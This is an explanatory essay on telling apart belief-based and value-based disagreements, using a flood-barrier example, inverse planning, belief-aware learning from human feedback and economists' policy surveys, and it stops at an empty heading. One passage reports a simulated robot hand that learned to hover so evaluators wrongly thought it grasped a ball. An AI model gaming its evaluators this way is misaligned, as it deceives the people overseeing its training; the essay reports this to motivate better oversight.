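# Inferring why people disagree, and using it to guide what an AI system should do

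## What is the source of a disagreement, and why would an AI system need to know it?

People who disagree about a course of action may want different things, or they may want the same thing and expect different results. The two cases can look identical from outside, because in both one person votes yes and another votes no. Telling them apart requires finding the *source* of the disagreement, which is the difference in belief, value or definition that would have to be resolved for the people to agree on what to do. Philosophers and mediators have long worked on this problem. AI researchers came to it more recently, because some of them want to build systems that act for a committee or a town instead of a single user, and such a system has to do something when the people it serves disagree.

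### A flood barrier

Suppose a town can build a flood barrier, and everyone counts its cost as 10. Ana thinks a flood has a probability of 0.4 and counts the loss from one as 50. A working barrier would spare her an expected loss of 0.4 × 50 = 20, so she votes for it. Ben values the barrier at only 5, so he votes against it. He might count the loss as 50, as Ana does, but think a flood has a probability of only 0.1 (0.1 × 50 = 5). Or he might accept her probability of 0.4 but count the loss as 12.5, perhaps because he lives up the hill (0.4 × 12.5 = 5).

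The arithmetic comes from expected utility theory, an account of how to choose when you are not sure what will follow from your acts. A *probability* here measures how confident a person is that something will happen, and a *utility* measures how good or bad that person holds an outcome to be. The expected utility of an act $A$ is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes $o$, weighted by their probabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes as

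$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o).$$

With the barrier, a resident loses 10 units of utility for certain. Without it, a resident who assigns probability $p$ to a flood and counts the loss from one as $L$ expects to lose $pL$. So the barrier is worth having when $p > 10/L$.

For the Ben who doubts the flood, that threshold is 10/50 = 0.2. A hydrologist who persuades him that the probability is really 0.4, or even 0.25, changes his vote. For the Ben on the hill the threshold is 10/12.5 = 0.8. He already accepts 0.4, and a new forecast of 0.6 would leave him voting no. (A forecast could still end his dispute with Ana, but only an extreme one. Above 0.8 he comes round to her side, and below 0.2 the barrier stops being worth its cost to Ana, who joins him. Anywhere in between, they can agree completely about the river and go on voting against each other.)

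The figure of 12.5 is meaningful only relative to Ben's other utilities, because utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number changes none of that person's choices. If we multiply the figures for the Ben who lives on the hill by four, he counts a flood as 50, just as Ana does, and the barrier as costing 40. "Ben minds floods less than Ana" and "Ben minds paying more than Ana" therefore imply the same choices, since his vote depends on how the loss from a flood compares with the cost of the barrier.

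People can also have different values while agreeing on which outcomes are better. Ana and both versions of Ben rank the outcomes alike: no flood and no bill is best, paying for the barrier comes next, and a flood without a barrier is worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. A walker who scores getting wet as 0, carrying the umbrella as 5 and staying dry without it as 10 should take it, because taking it has an expected score of 5 and leaving it has 4. A walker who agrees on the chance of rain and ranks the outcomes in the same order, but scores them as 2, 4 and 8, should leave it at home, because leaving it has an expected score of 4.4 and taking it has 4.

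A person's preference between uncertain options depends on both their *beliefs*, meaning what they take to be true or likely, and their *values*, meaning how good or bad they consider each outcome. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson made much the same distinction in 1944, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* recounts one of his examples, a wage dispute. The union wants higher pay and the company does not, and they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen or what the company can afford. The dispute would continue if they agreed on every figure but still had different aims, and it would end if their aims converged, even if some of the figures were still in doubt.

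### Five kinds of source

Classifying a disagreement as one of belief or value is too coarse for deciding what to do next. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a set of language models to extract arguments about AI from podcast interviews, and sorted the premises into five types. The appropriate response depends on which type of premise people disagree about.

| Source | What Ana and Ben might dispute | What could help |
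|---|---|---|
| Current fact | How high the existing embankment is | Checking |
| Forecast | How likely a flood is in the next twenty years | Waiting for evidence, or testing the forecasting method on past floods |
| Causal belief | Whether a barrier would stop the water or push it into the next street | Research |
| Definition | Whether a wet cellar counts as a flood | Clarification |
| Value | How bad a flood would be compared with the bill | Bargaining |

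These pairings are rough. Waiting for evidence is a poor way to settle a disagreement about flood risk if the evidence would be a flood. One type of disagreement can also look like another. If Ana counts wet cellars as floods and Ben counts only water on the ground floor, her estimate of 0.4 and his of 0.1 may both be correct, and a hydrologist who tried to correct Ben's forecast would be wasting time.

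*TruthSplit* (2026), which also uses language models to compare perspectives, classifies disagreements differently, with categories for value conflicts, differences of definition, differences of priority and "assumption gaps". An assumption gap can be empirical or normative, so a mediator can't tell from the label alone whether to look for evidence or start bargaining. The five-way sorting seems more useful for making that choice.

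Disputes often have several sources, some of which follow from others. Koçak and colleagues call a difference a *root* if it stands independently of the others and *derivative* if it would vanish once its root did. They compared what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Ray Dalio, the investor, had said in separate interviews about AI and employment. Both men expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they have four root differences. Two are causal: whether the gains will concentrate in few hands, and whether displacement will correct itself without deliberate policy. The other two concern values: whether the transition is desirable given the harm to social stability, and whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action. Evidence could presumably narrow the causal differences, but the two men would have to negotiate over the differences in values.

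A mediator can't always tell the source of a disagreement from what people say. Koçak and colleagues estimate that speakers left unstated about 42 per cent of their value premises and 40 per cent of their definitions, but 9 per cent of their claims of current fact. The models had to infer the unstated premises by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent, so the percentages depend partly on the method. Still, it is plausible that people state their facts but take their values for granted.

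### Where people part, and how they got there

Finding the premise on which two people disagree does not explain how each of them came to their view of it. Suppose Ben's 0.1 really is the source of the disagreement. He may have taken it from an old flood map. He may have heard Ana's 0.4 and dismissed it because the consultants behind it were badly wrong about the bypass. He may own the field where the barrier would stand. Or he may feel that taking flood warnings seriously would be disloyal, because nobody in his circle does.

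More information will not necessarily resolve a disagreement about beliefs. In each of these cases, Ana and Ben disagree about a forecast. A new map is likely to help if Ben relied on the old one. It does little if he distrusts the map-makers, though he might listen to a different messenger, and possibly nothing if he owns the field. Information, trust, interest and identity can each explain why someone holds a premise, and any of them can underlie any of the five kinds of source.

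Koçak and colleagues study where arguments diverge and make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do. They point out that the reasoning people express may differ from the private reasoning that produced their opinion. They do worry that the two questions could merge over time, as disagreements about AI that now rest on forecasts and causal beliefs harden into conflicts of identity and value. Evidence that might have settled those disagreements would then no longer do so.

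### How the problem reached AI research

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) presents this as a problem for AI. It describes twenty-nine research directions that might help reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Directions 22 to 24 deal with a single system that takes instructions from several *stakeholders*, the people or bodies on whose behalf it acts.

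The link to extinction is competition. Two companies or governments that cannot share control of a powerful system have a reason to race to build one, and racing tempts them to cut corners on safety. They would have less reason to race if a system could incorporate the beliefs and values of both. Critch and Krueger imagine two development teams who each believe their own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. If a trusted third party could help them agree in advance on who would probably win, they might merge their efforts and give the likely winner slightly more say.

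Critch and Krueger's Direction 22 is to model how a committee deliberates. A committee's instructions leave many details open, and a system could fill them in by working out what the members would have decided in a much longer meeting. To do that, it needs to know what each member wants now, and to have some idea of how much weight each member carries and how their opinions would shift as they talked. Critch and Krueger suggest starting from an existing model of several interacting agents, fitting it to the committee's observed behaviour and using the result to predict what the committee would conclude. They admit that this is in tension with Direction 21, which is to let a committee discuss an AI system in private, where the discussion cannot influence what the system does.

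Direction 23 is to moderate disagreements in belief. The agenda's example is a person organising a workshop. Invitees A, B and C will come only if she holds it at a certain beautiful and secluded venue. X, Y and Z would enjoy the venue too, but they wrongly think it is hard to reach by car. The organiser can resolve this without a compromise by saying in the invitation that the venue is a short taxi ride from the airport. In a variation, A complains that her date clashes with the Q Conference, B says it does not, and the organiser does not know who is right. She can ask both of them to check with the conference's organisers, and choose a date once they have an answer.

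Why someone holds a belief also matters here. Critch and Krueger suggest that a moderating system might notice when a conflict of interest seems to be biasing one overseer's assessment of a risk, and then encourage that overseer to reflect on it or recommend that they withdraw from the decision.

Direction 24 covers the disagreements that survive all this. When company directors reach an impasse about priorities, a good chief executive may find a plan that meets each director's concerns well enough for all of them to back it, though none of them has changed their mind. Critch and Krueger want AI systems that can help find such plans, and they expect that a system may have to represent the stakeholders' conflicting beliefs explicitly in order to do it. They also want stakeholders to be able to reveal a disagreement or a confusion without regretting it, for instance by telling only the system.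 (They attach warnings to these directions, about manipulation, groupthink and people losing the habit of seeking the truth.)

So a system of this kind could respond to an objection in at least two ways. It could try to resolve the belief behind the objection, or it could plan around the objection. To choose well, it needs to know the source of the disagreement.

### What a record of preferences leaves out

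The usual way of teaching an AI system what people want records very little about why they disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs or behaviours, and developers fit a reward function that predicts their choices, then train the system to score highly on it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) called preference-based alignment the dominant practice and observed that developers almost always pool the choices of many labellers. *Position* (2026), another critique, still describes preference-based alignment as dominant.

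A system that learned about the workshop in this way would record that A, B and C prefer the secluded venue and that X, Y and Z reject it. It might then choose an airport hotel that nobody much likes, even though all six would have been happy at the secluded venue if someone had mentioned the taxi.

The flood barrier example shows the same loss in numbers. A system that records only what the barrier is worth to each resident writes down 20 for Ana and 5 for Ben, whether Ben lives on the hill or doubts the flood. If it averages them, it gets 12.5, which is more than 10, so it recommends building. If Ben lives on the hill, that average is at least a trade-off between two real interests (assuming that Ana's units and Ben's are comparable, which is contentious). If Ben doubts the flood, he and Ana would lose the same 50, so the barrier is worth 5 to both of them if he is right and 20 to both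 if she is right. In that case, the system has averaged two estimates of the flood risk rather than traded off two interests.

The best-known mathematical argument for adding up preferences has the same limitation. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if all the people and the system acting for them maximise expected utility, and the system must prefer whatever they unanimously prefer, then the system's utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the theorem also requires the people to share the same beliefs, so it does not apply to Ana and the Ben who doubts the flood.

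A learner can also go wrong with only one person to learn from, by mistaking a false belief for a strange desire. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid as fast as possible. She prefers a path that heads left because she wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right. The left edge is actually a dead end, and a learner that assumes she knows this too concludes that she must find something there very rewarding.

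There is some experimental evidence that beliefs shift the choices people give as training data. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group of people a video of a simulated self-driving car overtaking safely, and another group a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious, to help improve the car. The people who had watched the crash leaned further towards the cautious drives. The effect was small (a Cliff's delta of 0.31, where 0 means that neither group tends to score higher and 1 means that everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other). Each group had only 46 people, and neither differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. The researchers also analysed only the answers people gave with extreme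 confidence. I would not rely on the size of the effect, but its direction is what one would expect if people judge a manoeuvre partly by what they think the car can handle.

Preferences that rest on beliefs also go out of date when those beliefs change. Suppose a new survey of the river puts the probability of a flood at 0.6, and everyone in town accepts it. If Ben opposed the barrier because he doubted the flood, it is now worth 30 to him and he wants it built. If he opposed it because he lives on the hill, it is worth 7.5 to him and he still votes no. A system that stored only his original value of 5 cannot tell which Ben it is acting for.

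## Can a system tell beliefs from values by watching what people choose?

A system cannot work out which Ben it is serving from votes on the barrier. Suppose the town votes repeatedly, with a different price each time. The barrier is worth 5 to both the Ben who doubts the flood and the Ben on the hill, so both vote yes whenever the price is below 5. A weaker barrier that stops only half of all floods would be worth 2.5 to both. With enough of these votes, a system could estimate the product of probability and loss to any precision, but it could not determine either factor.

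Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. Two explanations predict the same data, so more data of the same kind can't help anyone choose between them.

### Probability times utility

The problem goes well beyond barriers. Write $p(s)$ for the probability a person gives to a state of the world $s$ (here, flood or no flood), and $u(a,s)$ for the utility of what act $a$ brings about in that state. Now pick any other probabilities $q(s)$, as long as they are above zero wherever $p(s)$ is. Then

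$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(a,s)\right].$$

The left side describes a person with beliefs $p$ and values $u$, and the right side describes a person with beliefs $q$ and the values in square brackets. The two assign the same expected utility to every act, so they would make the same choices in every situation, including bets.

The values in the brackets are odd, though. Suppose $p$ is Ben's forecast (0.1 for a flood, 0.9 for none) and $q$ is Ana's (0.4 and 0.6). To choose as Ben does, a person with Ana's forecast would have to count every outcome in a flood at 0.1/0.4, or a quarter, of its usual value, and every outcome without one at 0.9/0.6, or one and a half times, its usual value. Economists call this *state-dependent utility*, because an outcome's value depends on the state in which it occurs.

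In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard method for deriving both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices. He assumed that outcomes are worth the same in every state, and under that assumption only one set of probabilities fits the choices. But choices alone cannot confirm the assumption. An observer can tell from Ben's choices that he prefers more money to less whether or not the river floods, but not whether an extra pound means as much to him after a flood as before one.

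### What breaks the tie

A system that accepts Savage's assumption can offer Ben a side bet. Suppose a ticket pays 10 if the river floods, in the same units as the price of the barrier. The ticket is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the Ben who doubts the flood and 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the Ben on the hill, so the system can infer Ben's probability from how much he values the ticket. It can then divide his expected loss of 5 by that probability to find what he would lose in a flood, which is 50 for the Ben who doubts the flood and 12.5 for the Ben on the hill.

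A system could misread Ben's bet if money matters more to him after a flood. Suppose the doubting Ben has no insurance, and would be so short of cash after a flood that money would be worth six times as much to him. He would then pay up to 4 for the ticket. (At that price, he comes out 6 ahead if there is a flood, which he values at 36, and loses 4 if there isn't. Multiplied by his probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the gain and the loss both come to 3.6.) A system that assumed money had a constant value would conclude that he believed the 0.4 forecast. This is a realistic problem, because floods do change how much money is worth to people. A better bet would offer a prize that Ben values equally whether or not there is a flood, perhaps a donation to a charity abroad, but the system would still be assuming that he values it equally.

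New information can also tell the two Bens apart, as the new survey of the river did, but only if Ben believes it. If he keeps voting no at a price of 10, he may live on the hill, or he may doubt the flood and distrust the surveyors.

The system can also look for choices where it already knows what Ben believes. Suppose the river is over its banks and everyone can see that the town will be under water by nightfall. The doubting Ben would then pay up to 50 for pumps that could save the town, and the Ben on the hill would pay up to 12.5.

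The system could also ask Ben how likely he thinks a flood is. This is easy and probably the first thing to try. But he might distort his answer if he thinks it will affect the decision, and he may not know why he votes as he does. His values may also have influenced his estimate, since people sometimes come to believe what suits them.

### Running a model of choice backwards

*Bayesian inverse planning* is the usual way to combine such evidence. It starts with a model of how a person's beliefs $b$ and values $v$ produce an action $a$. A common choice lets people make mistakes, but fewer of them when the stakes are high:

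$$P(a \mid b, v) \propto e^{\alpha\, EU_{b,v}(a)}.$$

Here $EU_{b,v}(a)$ is the expected utility of the action to someone with those beliefs and values. When $\alpha$ is 0 the person chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows they pick the best option more and more reliably. The designer then sets a prior $P(b,v)$, which records how plausible each combination of beliefs and values is before anyone has acted. After an action, Bayes' rule gives the updated probabilities, called the *posterior*:

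$$P(b, v \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, v)\,P(b, v).$$

Suppose a system initially gives the two Bens equal probability, and Ben votes against the barrier at a price of 10. Building it would leave either Ben 5 worse off, so both are equally likely to vote no, and the vote doesn't change the system's probabilities. Someone then offers Ben the flood ticket for 2, and he declines. On average, buying it would have cost the doubting Ben 1 and gained the Ben on the hill 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the doubting Ben declines with probability 0.73 and the Ben on the hill with probability 0.12. If the system has ruled out state-dependent utility, it now gives probability 0.86 to the hypothesis that Ben doubts the flood.

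If the designer had started the system at 90 to 10 in favour of the hill, it would have stayed there after a thousand votes on the barrier. Its report would repeat the designer's guess but look like something the system had learned about Ben.

The same calculation works for a series of actions. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) lists every combination of goal and starting situation, gives each one a weight, and multiplies that weight by the probability of each action as it happens. To keep this manageable, it assumes that the person being watched knows the situation perfectly. The observer may still be unsure what that person believes, but the belief can never be wrong, so the method excludes the doubting Ben if the flood risk really is 0.4.

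*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. Its model discounts a reward that is $d$ steps away by a factor of $1/(1+kd)$, where a larger $k$ means more impatience. Someone who discounts like this may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30, but take the 100 when the thirtieth day arrives. A "naive" planner does not foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

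The test case is a small map with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. One walker sets off on the shortest path to the cafe, passes a Donut Store and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to the nearer branch, so a model with only preferences and random error can explain her route only as a mistake. The model of Evans and colleagues can explain it as naive planning by someone who likes the cafe somewhat more. Another walker takes a long way round to the cafe. She may be avoiding the doughnuts, but if the Noodle Shop on her route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. What we can infer about her taste for noodles then depends on what she believed. If she was confident that the shop was open, her route suggests that she likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence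 about whether she likes them.

The researchers compared the model's conclusions with those of human onlookers. In one experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker was well informed, and had seen her choose the cafe before, gave their highest ratings to explanations involving temptation. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without being told what the walker knew. The model and the onlookers ranked the same three of four kinds of explanation highest, and both put false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. A third experiment showed 50 people three walks, two ending at a Donut Store and one at the cafe. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of the people agreed (plus or minus 7 points), which does not rule out an even split.

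These results suggest that the model handles ambiguity roughly as people do. They cannot show that its answers are right, because the walker is fictional and there is no fact about what she wanted. Evans and colleagues list as a priority finding a better standard than human guesses.

### Mistaken beliefs about how a machine works

If a system already knows what someone is trying to achieve, it can use their failures to work out what they believe. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* with people operating a machine they did not fully understand. Their method assumed that each person acts nearly optimally for the machine as they imagine it, and searched for the imagined machine that best explained the person's actions.

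One task isn't enough to infer a user's beliefs. If the user always wants to reach the same spot, a learner can explain any action by supposing the user thinks every button leads there. So the researchers used several tasks with different goals, and a single set of beliefs about the machine had to explain the user's actions in all of them.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. They crashed often, and seemed to play as though gravity were weaker than it was. The algorithm found that their actions suited a slower version of the game better. It then worked out what each player was trying to do in that slower game and fired whichever thruster would achieve it in the real one. Players landed significantly more often with this help. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that their intended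 actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The improvement is good evidence that the inferred model was useful, but weaker evidence that the players held a false belief about gravity. Someone who understands the physics but reacts too slowly might play the same way. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know how a system works but lack the mental resources to plan with that knowledge.

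In a separate simulation, the researchers compared their method, which first learns people's beliefs from tasks with known goals, with one that estimates goals and beliefs together. Joint estimation beat random guessing but did much worse than their method. A mediator in the town would rarely have tasks with known goals to learn from, because Ben's goals are part of what the mediator needs to find out.

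### When people may not be rational

A well-chosen bet can tell the two Bens apart because both are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without the assumption of rationality. They describe a person using a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would add nothing.

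Even so, any values at all are compatible with the behaviour. For whatever values the observer likes to imagine, there is some planner that would turn them into what the person does. The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and they find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

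- Ben has no values, and acts as he does whatever the consequences.
- Ben values only doing exactly what he does at each moment, and succeeds perfectly.
- Ben hates doing exactly what he does, and always picks the worst option available.

Any full explanation of Ben has to contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each explanation on the list is that description plus a few lines of program. A sensible account of Ben would also have to include details such as how strongly each of his biases affects him and in which situations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is therefore longer than the absurd ones, though they offer this part as a conjecture, with a mostly qualitative argument.

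Another result does not depend on the conjecture. If we take the sensible account, reverse all of Ben's values, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever it is given, the new account predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Ben wants to keep his house dry, or wants it flooded and consistently acts against that goal. Asking him wouldn't settle the matter, because his answer is more behaviour, and a Ben who always acts against his own values would also misreport them.

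People still judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from observation alone. A designer can build some of these assumptions into a system. Evans and colleagues did so by considering only a short list of ways to go wrong, and Reddy and colleagues by treating the goal as known. Armstrong and Mindermann also think it promising to start by assuming that people are roughly rational, then adjust that assumption to fit the data.

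This seems a good enough answer to the absurd explanations, since almost nobody would object to a system that assumed Ben does not want a flood. It is less reassuring when stakeholders disagree about who is being unreasonable. Ana might regard Ben's 0.1 as denial, and Ben might regard her 0.4 as panic. Armstrong and Mindermann point to research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which one person changed their judgement of what was rational after hearing an argument. A system that serves both sides may have to choose a standard of rationality that one of them rejects.

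### Beliefs in training data

Some researchers have begun to add beliefs to the models that developers use to learn from human feedback. Marklund and Van Roy, whose treasure hunter wrongly thought that the grid wrapped around, propose scoring a clip of behaviour by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T).$$

The first term adds up the rewards $r$ for each state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ in the clip. The second term, $V$, is how well the person expects things to go from the final state $s_T$ onwards. If two people have the same $r$ but a different $V$, they want the same thing but expect different results.

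To test this, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed the grid wrapped around. The two chose differently between clips, but the learner recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range between the lowest and highest reward. Comparing clips that end in the same place sped up learning, because $V$ is then equal on both sides and cancels out. As in the tie-breaker with known beliefs, the learner can ignore the forecast when both options share it.

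The simulated people chose according to the very model that the learner was fitting, so the experiment shows that the method works if people are like that. The basic proof also assumes that people expect the events in a clip to have only a passing effect on the future, which would be a strange thing to assume about a permanent flood barrier. (Adding fictitious states to the model gets round this in some cases.)

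Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, deal with beliefs about what an AI system has already done. In a well-known early experiment, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and evaluators watching on video sometimes thought that it had grasped it. Their approval taught the robot to hover. If a learner knew what the evaluators believed, it could credit their approval to grasping instead. Lang and Forré represent the evaluation of an observation $o$ as

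$$G(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_{\omega}(o)\,R_{\omega},$$

where $\epsilon_{\omega}(o)$ is how strongly the evaluator believes that feature $\omega$ is present and $R_{\omega}$ is how much they like it. Once the beliefs are known, each evaluation is an equation in the unknown values, as Ben's 5 is once the system knows his probability.

Some ambiguity can remain. If an evaluator thinks every hand that grasps the ball also moves gently, the learner can't tell how much of the approval is for grasping and how much is for gentleness. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can actually occur. Nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré also show that a richer model of those beliefs is enough if it can represent everything the true model can.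 They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI system, but did not test this on human evaluators.

Dandekar and colleagues, who showed people the video of the crashing car, calculated how much reward an AI system can lose because of a labeller's mistaken beliefs. Their labellers judge an action partly by how well they think the system will behave afterwards. If a labeller's estimate of an action's value differs by $\delta$ from the estimate they would make with the beliefs that produce the best training, the trained system loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected reward, where $\gamma$ is the weight it gives to each later step relative to the one before. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is 100 times the error, so the guarantee is weak. It also assumes that labellers compare single steps and never choose carelessly.

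In a simulated grid with cliffs, the researchers varied how often the robot moved at random and how often the labeller thought it did. When robots moved at random half the time, those trained by labellers who knew this averaged a score of −7.4. Those trained by labellers who expected perfect control averaged −8.5, because they learned to walk along the cliff edge. But when robots moved at random a tenth of the time, labellers who expected perfect control got better results than labellers who knew the truth (3.1 against 1.5).

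Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about a system's known limitations before collecting their preferences. This is often easier than inferring their beliefs afterwards, but it requires the developer to know which belief is correct, and that is what Ana and Ben are arguing about.

### Raters who really disagree

The closest work so far to a public dispute is about what chatbots should be allowed to say. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied why people often disagree when rating chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. They distinguish mistakes about the task, vague instructions, and differences in values, and point out that each needs a different response. They chose not to ask raters for their reasons, partly because of the cost and partly because psychologists have found that people often can't report accurately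 how they reached a decision.

Their method estimates each rater's decision rule with an Annotator Policy Model. A language model first lists the features in each conversation, such as a mention of a weapon or a chatbot changing the subject. The method then finds a short set of rules about those features that reproduces the rater's labels. Because every rater's rules use the same list of features, researchers can compare the rules directly.

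To check the method, Oesterling and colleagues told one copy of a language model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The rules inferred for the two copies reflected this difference. On ordinary labels from five language models, the rules matched 71 to 83 per cent of new cases, so the paper's headline figure of over 80 per cent applies only to the better results.

They then used the method on 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters had marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user said, though they were told to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot dodged a harmful remark without refusing or correcting it, a case the instructions did not clearly cover. Groups also differed. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters as a group labelled this unsafe, while raters with a high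 school education or less labelled it safe.

The labels don't establish that group differences like this one are differences in values, as Oesterling and colleagues present them. College-educated raters may care more about bad medical advice, or they may think it more likely that tea will keep a sick person from seeing a doctor. A rater who calls a reply unsafe is combining the chance of harm with how bad the harm would be, just as Ben does when he votes. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the models show what raters disagree about "but not why", and they leave separating values from assessments of risk to future work. An obvious first step would be to ask each rater how likely a reply was to cause harm.

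### Has anyone tried this on a policy dispute?

None of these studies inferred why people disagree about what a group should do. Their subjects were fictional diners, video game players, simulated robot owners, people judging clips of driving, and people rating chatbots. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a benchmark that does require AI systems to infer goals and beliefs jointly, is about people looking for objects in containers. In its questions, the system is given a belief and must infer a goal, or the reverse, so it gets some of the information that Ben's vote doesn't provide.

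The people who rated chatbot replies had real disagreements with consequences for others, but nobody separated the raters' beliefs from their values. Researchers who separated the two usually simulated the people or fixed the goal in advance.

A proper test could start with residents who are divided over a real proposal. The system would predict which of them doubt the flood will happen and which mind it less. Researchers would then publish new evidence about the river and see whose votes changed, though they would still need some way to check who believed the evidence. Data would also be scarce, because most residents vote on a flood barrier once, while Marklund and Van Roy's learner needed thousands of comparisons to learn one goal on a grid of 25 squares. A system serving residents would have to rely heavily on what they say in surveys, forecasts and arguments, as well as on what they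 choose.

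## What do real policy disputes turn out to rest on?

Researchers have looked for the source of real disputes in at least three ways: asking people about both their beliefs and their values, asking what evidence would change their minds, and analysing the arguments they have already made in public. Economists who disagree about policy seem to differ mostly in their values, while people who disagree about the dangers of AI seem to differ mostly in what they expect to happen and why. This contrast is partly real, but each method is also biased towards the result it produced.

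### Asking economists what they believe and value

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that disputes over economic policy usually come from different judgements about how the economy works. If he was right, economists should agree more about policy as they learn more about its effects.

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1997) tested this with a survey in *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* In the summer of 1996 they sent a questionnaire to specialists in labour economics and in public economics (the study of taxes and government spending) at 40 leading American research universities. Sixty-five labour economists replied (39 per cent of those who received it), as did 69 public economists (66 per cent). Respondents rated each proposal on a line from "strongly oppose" (0) to "strongly favor" (100). They also estimated relevant quantities, such as how many teenage jobs would disappear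 if the minimum wage rose by 10 per cent.

Four more questions were about values: whether the federal government should do more to redistribute income, whether it should do more if redistribution did no economic damage, whether policy should put more weight on equity or on efficiency, and whether it should put more weight on individual or on social responsibility.

The economists disagreed widely. At least three quarters of them took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, an increase in the petrol tax. On a typical proposal, their answers were about as spread out as marks placed evenly along the line.

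To see what went with these opinions, Fuchs and his co-authors fitted an equation of this form to each proposal:

$$\text{opinion} = a\cdot\text{estimates} + b\cdot\text{values} + c\cdot\text{party} + \text{error}.$$

$a$, $b$ and $c$ are sets of weights, chosen to make the predicted opinions as close as possible to the real ones. If setting all the weights in $b$ to zero makes the predictions significantly worse, then people's values help predict their opinions even when their estimates and party are already known.

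Values passed this test for all six labour proposals and five of the seven public economics proposals. Estimates passed it for one labour proposal (abolishing a federal affirmative action programme) and two public economics proposals. Party added little once values were in the equation.

The table below shows how much of the variation in opinion each set of answers accounts for on its own, where 1 would be all of it. (The figures carry a penalty for using more questions, so they can dip below zero when the answers are useless as predictors.)

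| Proposal | Estimates alone | Values alone |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Let workers form a union once most have signed cards | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| End the affirmative action programme | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Raise the petrol tax | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| Expand tax breaks for retirement saving | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Pay for schools from state rather than local funds | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Replace part of the payroll tax with compulsory saving | 0.04 | −0.02 |

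The minimum wage result fits Friedman's view least well. Economists were then arguing bitterly about whether a higher minimum wage destroyed jobs, yet their estimates of the job losses barely predicted whether they supported an increase. The link became significant when Fuchs and colleagues dropped one extreme answer, but was no longer significant once they took values into account. Labour economists may care more about who gains from a minimum wage than about the number of jobs.

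School funding fits Friedman's view much better. Economists who thought that state funding would raise test scores tended to favour it, and knowing their values did not help predict their opinions. Neither their values nor their beliefs about a policy's effects predicted their opinions on compulsory saving. Fuchs and colleagues suspect that respondents were imagining different schemes, which would make the disagreement partly about definitions.

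Research can lead experts to agree on an estimate even when they disagree about policy. Half of the labour economists put the effect of unions on their members' pay between 10 and 15 per cent, which is unusually close agreement for this survey. Fuchs and colleagues credit H. Gregg Lewis, who spent many years reconciling the studies on the question. The respondents still disagreed about whether to make unions easier to form. An earlier survey of 464 economists found a similar pattern. They largely agreed on questions that were mostly about how the economy works, but disagreed very widely on the seven about what the government should do.

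### What the values questions measured

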